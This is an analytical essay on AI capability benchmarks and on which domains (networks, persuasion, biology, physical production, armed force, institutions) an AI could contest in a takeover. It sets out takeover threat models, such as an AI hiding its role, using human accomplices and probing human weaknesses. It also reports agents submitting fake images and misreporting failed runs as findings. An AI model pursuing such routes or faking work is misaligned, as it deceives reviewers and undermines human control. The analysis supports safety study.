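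Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged two to sixteen, because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns about this effect in benchmarks that cover models from 2019 to 2025, since almost any test would rank models released years apart in the same order. Rankings might agree much less for models released within a few months of one another.

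### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once all the new models score close to 100% on a test, the test can't be used to compare them, and its replacement may be too hard for any older model. The index links old tests to new ones through the models that have taken both.

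The index treats a model's capability like a chess player's Elo rating, and gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states the relationship as a formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model, which is its ECI.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

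A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the formula gives it an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the known scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

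The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ. The size of each step depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 150 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 170.

The index also treats ability as one-dimensional. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Separate indices for particular fields show some of this unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. If the slopes are like those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a three-point lead corresponds to about 6 to 15 percentage points on a benchmark where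 the weaker model scores 50%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report a similar weakness in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first overall on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate to test the fields where the best models are most valuable. That makes sense for customers, but government is one of the fields that would matter most in a contest for control.

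These differences are small compared with those between models and people. Most people can solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and those models correctly on both tests. The general factor is good evidence that next year's models will beat this year's at most things, but researchers have to give models and people the same tasks to find out where models do better than people.

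### Research tasks

OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, finish the research tasks its own staff give them. It published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished without human help.

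| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This 54-point gap between two technical jobs at the same company is more than twice as large as the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks since March.

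OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone. Task selection could also skew the comparison between kinds of task, if researchers give agents only the easy monitoring jobs but let them attempt hard serving code.

An average success rate is especially misleading for a project that needs several skills. If an agent succeeds at one kind of task 79% of the time and another 25% of the time, its average is 52%. But if a project needs one success of each kind, and the two are independent, the agent would finish it unaided only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). A takeover attempt would probably require many such successes, although an AI could retry steps where failure has no serious consequences.

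Unreliable agents can still be very useful to people who check their work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. An AI acting against human wishes would have to check its own work.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of task that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time, based on METR's timings of people who know the field. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, discusses what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure is how long the tasks take people, and the model itself might take a few minutes or many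 hours.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and time horizons in other areas can be very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions, but were growing about as fast.

Real work may also be harder than test tasks of the same length. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks. Yet a year earlier, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than that on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tasks and different definitions of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. One obvious difficulty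 is that a fair test of month-long tasks requires paying people to spend a month on each.

Models do best on precise problems with definite answers. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

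The same model did much worse when the work was less precise. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on tasks from their own organisation, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded each result against the standards they apply to employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every result.

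In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then based its conclusion on those failures, reporting them as an important finding about the models' abilities. A physicist who made the same mistake might have noticed that the result looked odd.

Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

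### Paid work and business

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole projects that clients have paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Human reviewers compare each agent's result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

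| Date of results | Best system | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure, about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, but the best agents still fail most of the projects.

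Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. By July the agents worked in a loop, in which a second AI inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for its competitors, because it costs more to run. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%.

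METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, but this did not predict which of these projects the agents would fail. A long programming job is usually harder for a model than a short one, but a short job in 3D modelling may be harder than either. AI graders were also poor substitutes for human reviewers, overestimating GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. AI systems that find a task hard may be equally bad at noticing that another AI has failed at it, which would be a problem for a group of AIs trying to manage without people.

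Results also vary widely in office work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where agents had to handle changing responsibilities while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%.

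Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, set a much longer test by asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues.

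Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan at the end of a semester. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20–40%. The experiment is good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but it did not test whether Fable can run one, because Mollick stopped before the business opened. He stopped partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor service.

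### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems will probably remain uneven. The paper calls an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like a typical human's, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one area and below human level in another, or combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make.

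The paper starts from a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but argues that no one can turn it into a single score without making arbitrary choices. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number. "Human-level" is no better as a standard, because it favours what humans happen to find easy, such as language, over what they find hard, such as abstract logic.

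The paper then argues that systems built very differently from human brains should make different mistakes from humans. Its main example is image-recognition software, which can mistake one object for another when researchers alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some critics concluded that such software does not really understand what it recognises, but later experiments indicated that it was responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. The paper compares these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans are unintelligent.

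The paper is right that a strange mistake is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. It is less convincing on the value of a single score. Abilities are fairly strongly correlated among AI models, so reducing them to one number loses less information than it would if the correlations were weak. A single score works reasonably well for ranking models but badly for comparing them with people.

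The paper also predicts that people will keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. This doesn't follow from the difference in architecture alone. A pocket calculator works nothing like a human brain, yet people aren't more reliable than it at any long multiplication. Different methods are likely to produce different errors, but the machine's errors won't necessarily be worse than a person's in any particular area.

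Mollick's experience suggests that the remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. He judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he no longer sees many simple errors or invented facts. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it produced an accurate but joyless website full of tests. After he complained, it made a childish bell-ringing game. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Mollick had to find it and point it out first.

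### How quickly the gaps close

Others expect most of these weaknesses to disappear as models improve, and the ECI formula shows how that could happen. Suppose two tasks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and both have a slope of 0.1.

| Capability of the model | Easier task | Harder task | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% | 22 |
| 150 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 170 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
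| 190 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

As a model's capability rises, the gap between its performance on the easier task and the harder one first widens and then almost vanishes. A model with a score of 150 would look extremely uneven even though the tasks involve only one ability. The tasks differ in difficulty by as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ in score, and those models came out about 14 months apart. At that pace, a model released 14 months from now would do as well on the harder task as today's model does on the easier one.

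Some gaps have closed even faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models at first had trouble beating the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but half a year later they won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. On OpenAI's research tasks, though, the gap in success rates between the shorter and longer tasks hardly changed, from 10 percentage points in March to 11 in October, because success at both rose by about the same amount.

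A low score can also reflect a poor set-up, as the inspection loop on the Remote Labor Index suggests. OpenAI found that changing two settings improved GPT-5.6's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense a long record of its actions. Neither change required new training, so weaknesses of this kind could disappear quickly.

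The table is based on the assumption that a single ability determines performance on both tasks. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor. In its "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer that improves it improves everything. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

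Epoch AI sees the "Claudiness" component as some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily. But this spending could still be the fastest way to improve a general ability, and Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence strong.

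The difference matters for takeover because in the deep world, an AI that became very good at research would also become good at politics and physical logistics without anyone planning it. In the contingent world, it would mostly acquire skills that developers pay to train. That offers limited reassurance, since companies will pay for an AI that can negotiate, plan and manage a supply chain. The weaknesses most likely to last would be those that nobody has noticed and those in tasks that few customers want or that are hard to grade.

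### A hidden weakness in Go

Programs that play the board game Go had a weakness of this last kind. They had been far better than the best humans for years, but in early 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during the games.

Pelrine had learned the method from a Go program described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. Human experts could learn to use the method themselves. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, so systems trained in similar ways may share weaknesses.

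Repairing the weakness proved difficult. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Two trained the program on examples of the attack, and the third replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, since the rules never change and a developer can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows.

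KataGo remained far better than Pelrine in ordinary play, so it was superior on average but not against every strategy, even within one board game. This might give some comfort to people who hope to defeat a hostile AI, because a superhuman system can still lose badly to an opponent who knows its weaknesses.

But years of ordinary games against human experts had not exposed the weakness. It was found by a computer search against a copy of the program that could not adapt its play. Developers can run such a search on their own models before anything goes wrong. People fighting an escaped AI might not have a copy to practise on, and an AI that kept losing in the same way could notice and change its approach. An AI could also search for weaknesses in people, by testing millions of messages or tricks on models of human behaviour until it found one that worked.

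## Which environments AI systems could contest

An AI system can contest an environment if it has a realistic chance of winning there against people who resist. That depends on its abilities, but also on how quickly it learns whether its actions have worked, how much physical or human help it needs, and what people can fall back on when they are losing. Feedback matters because a trick that works on a model of human behaviour may still fail on real people.

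### Computer networks

To attack a computer system, someone usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner never allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at both tasks that it offered the model only to selected organisations, for securing their own software.

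Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds clear public evidence of a jump in only one of the two skills, writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index similar to its general index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). Its successor, Mythos 5, did only modestly better on such tests.

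The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations, with Mythos Preview completing the whole attack in three of ten attempts on a network where every other model had failed. But Quinn, a technology journalist, reports that AISI could not tell from its tests whether the model posed a serious threat to well-defended systems.

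The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to do so. Mythos Preview found much less in code that people had already checked thoroughly. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's main advantages seem to be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter, so people spend less time checking its findings.

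Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and this may help them more than using different models that are equally capable. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has a tool that finds 90 of them. If the two tools find flaws independently, the defender fixes 90, and the attacker can expect to find nine of the remaining ten. If both sides use the same model and it finds the same 90 flaws each time, the attacker finds none of the remaining ten. Real cases probably fall in between.

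The defender also has to repair flaws before an attacker exploits them, and repairs are slow. Anthropic (2026) has outside security firms check the flaws Claude finds in open-source software, then gives maintainers time to fix them before anyone publishes the details. An attacker doesn't have to wait for either step. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

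AI has also made formal proof, a stronger kind of defence, more practical. A formal proof covers every input of a given kind, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Such proofs used to take experts years, so they were impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs share) and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

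According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points where test programs feed data into the libraries. They concern whether the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a particular mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

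In Grace's terms, a proof like this removes headroom, because even a superintelligence cannot cause a crash that the proof rules out. But the proof rules out only the problems it covers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a checked proof depends on its model of the software and its specification, the statement of what the software should do. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that modeling and specification need experts, but the point is sound. A billing program that provably never crashes might still charge the wrong customer. A proof about code also does not stop an employee from giving away a password.

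An attacker on computer networks needs little from the physical world beyond computers to run on, and often learns within seconds whether an exploit works. If an attack succeeds, people can disconnect the affected machines and restore them from backups. But a hospital or a bank can't operate for long with its machines disconnected, and backups help only if the attacker couldn't reach them.

### Persuasion

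Persuasion matters even to a hacker, for example to obtain passwords, and it matters more to an AI that needs votes, money or accomplices. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

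Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. At that rate, another ten points would take roughly two million times as much (10^(10/1.59) ≈ 2 million). Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, by having a second model choose the most promising of at least twelve replies at each turn. So persuasive AI doesn't require a leading company's resources,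 which makes it harder to control. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These experiments compared models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, using the same kind of scale. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions, relative to a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI shifted them.

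| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their scores rose by only one point from their earlier results, which could be chance. None of the 275 people whose results the researchers estimated individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

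Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The more such claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which partners were making things up.

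This advantage clearly depends on the environment. Producing the most arguments is an advantage in a text chat, but nobody can use 294 words a second in a spoken conversation. AI might still win there, since it could be patient and well informed, but these experiments give no reason to expect the same lead. The experiments also used strangers, who lack the trust that an old friend or a respected doctor starts with, and did not test experienced politicians or negotiators.

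A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to do little better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But giving away part of a pound just received is a very small sacrifice, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade an engineer to betray an employer.

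The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to people to keep their support. This is plausible because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but a chatbot that kept pushing the same cause would be easier to notice.

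Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. The conversations about opinions took place in a paid study and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger's political messages that much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies much more than its persuasiveness. They also warn that the companies that build the models could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The advantage would then belong to people, unless the models pursued aims of their own.

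### Biology

A persuader can tell from each reply how the last message was received, but biological experiments can take days or weeks, and someone has to carry them out. AI's ability in biology therefore looks very different on a computer than in a laboratory.

AI models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices who could use AI models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. Their odds of a correct answer were about four times as high.

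In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this carries over to practical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

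So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Most likely, AI helped beginners a little and got them started sooner, but did not make them competent virologists.

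Poor advice partly held participants back, as the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model or other resource, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work by hand. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes about materials. The need for manual skill will probably last longer. The result is also limited evidence of what AI could do for trained biologists, who already have that skill.

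AI can contribute more directly by designing molecules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code, a task for which biologists usually use specialised software. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. A partner company tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (about 11%) attached, with at least one success for every target.

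The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had reported a success rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which supplied the proteins' chemical sequences and chose which designs to test. On a computer test of a related skill, however, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Generalist models may soon lead in protein design, at least in computer tests, although Goldfeder and colleagues expected a generalist to do worse than a dedicated system at the neighbouring task of protein folding.

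Even then, about nine in ten of the designs in the first laboratory round failed to attach, and only laboratory tests could show which ones. An AI working in biology needs equipment, supplies and either skilled people or automated laboratories that someone maintains. Suppliers and staff therefore have several chances to notice something wrong. If a dangerous disease did spread, people could still isolate themselves and develop vaccines, though perhaps only after many deaths.

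### Physical production and the lack of a body

The need for hands is part of a more general objection to AI takeover, that AI has no body. A program can plan a power station but can't pour the concrete for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to this view.

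He replies that AI can use other bodies. It could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and it could speed up robotics research or build its own robots. It might not even need machines, because people already do a lot for others they have never met. An office worker may follow emailed instructions for years without seeing the person who writes them.

An AI with money could hire a courier, rent a warehouse or order parts, and none of the people involved would have to know who their customer was. Lacking a body therefore doesn't prevent an AI from getting individual physical tasks done, but it is a bigger barrier to running an economy.

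One limit on AI systems' ability to contest physical environments is that existing machines do narrow jobs. Factories around the world have millions of robots, but most repeat a few movements in surroundings that people have arranged for them. A hijacked self-driving car can travel by road, but it can't replace a burnt-out transformer. Better robots would change this, and AI could help design them, but people would have to build at least the first ones.

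The other reason is that strangers usually obey instructions because of the institutions behind them. The office worker trusts the emails because an employer pays a salary and a court would enforce the contract. An AI can use this trust as long as it appears to be an ordinary customer or manager. Once people know they are working for an enemy, many will stop, as some would in any occupied country. Others will carry on for money or out of fear. So the reply is stronger for an AI that hides than for one that fights openly.

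AI depends on physical production. Its chips come from a small number of factories, which rely on specialised machines and very pure materials from many countries. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and it needs cooling and technicians to replace failed parts. An AI that had to do without people would have to take over much of this supply chain, including the mines and power lines, before its existing hardware wore out. Stockpiles of spare parts would give it more time, but it would still need a way to install them.

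Faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the physical parts of a project. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Suppose a project needs 90 days of thinking and 10 days of deliveries and tests. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast as before. If the original project instead needs 50 days of thinking and 50 of physical work, it takes 50.5 days, only about twice as fast. An AI could shorten the physical work by planning better and making fewer mistakes, but it would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting.

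People have a strong position in this environment because they already occupy it. They can work many machines by hand, cut a cable or refuse to unload a ship. These actions would be expensive, and people would first have to agree that there was something to resist, because one technician who walks out is easy to replace.

### Armed force

Modern armed forces need the same physical support as data centres, and people who can give orders. AI has entered this environment mainly by helping those people decide faster. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system used AI to help with targeting. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

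One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. In press reports, American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision to fire, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

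Formal authority means less when there is little time to use it. An officer who approves almost everything a system suggests still has the right to decide, but has handed much of the decision to the system. A single team approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working around the clock would have had nearly half an hour. It is impossible to say how much the people approving targets were really deciding without knowing how many of them checked each one and what they could see.

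This is still far from AI contesting people's control of armed force. The strikes used aircraft and missiles that people had loaded and maintained, and commanders could have stopped using the software. An AI misusing such a system could perhaps distort which targets people saw, but it would rely on them not checking. Some feedback also arrives much faster than other feedback. A camera may show within minutes that a missile has hit a building, but finding out that the building was a school can take much longer.

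The situation would change if armies gave AI systems control of large numbers of armed drones, because far fewer people would be able to refuse an order. Factories and crews would still have to supply the drones with ammunition and fuel or batteries, but existing supplies might be enough for a short conflict.

### Governments and firms

AI systems can get some kinds of authority only if people grant them, such as the authority to fire, a court's jurisdiction, or control of a manager's budget. Scoring well on a test does not confer that authority, so the important measure in this environment is how much people let AI systems decide.

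People in companies are delegating a great deal of work to AI systems. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

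These figures measure use rather than authority. The sessions were interactive, so a person directed the agent and could reject its output. The figures also come from programming, where a wrong answer often shows up quickly because the program fails, whereas a bad decision about whom to promote may go unnoticed for years. The research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided are a little closer to delegated responsibility, but OpenAI's staff still choose the tasks.

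Governments have sometimes delegated authority to much cruder software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, automatically sent repayment demands to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those spent out of work and on benefits. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing, and eventually accepted that the scheme was unlawful.

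No one would call that software intelligent. It had power because officials had given it the state's authority and made its mistakes hard to challenge. This supports Patel's point that power and intelligence are different, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because officials who will give that much authority to a simple calculation may give more to a system that is usually right.

Robodebt also shows how people can challenge an automated system. Victims went to court, journalists and politicians took up their cases, and the government stopped the scheme and repaid the money. These remedies took years, and they worked because people still ran the courts and the government. They would be weaker if judges and ministers relied on similar systems to make decisions, or if no one remembered how to do the work without them.

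An AI could also use institutions without permission, for example by acting through a company that a human accomplice owns. That would get around Grace's point that AI systems may not be able to own things. The AI would still have to produce results that satisfied banks, customers and tax inspectors, and current agents are unreliable at long, varied work. Gradual delegation therefore looks like the more likely route, since it requires only a series of decisions that each save someone time, and no deception.

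### What extinction would require

A takeover need not kill anyone, but many people who worry about AI fear extinction. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

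Vermeer's team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that even a nuclear war using every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, but found that both would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. This is partly because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

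According to the team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, both persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and kept operating after society had collapsed.

The experiments on persuasion are relevant to the third requirement, though changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than recruiting an accomplice to mass murder. The fourth requirement is the furthest from current abilities. An AI that killed the people who maintain its power supply would soon stop working, unless it had already replaced them with machines.

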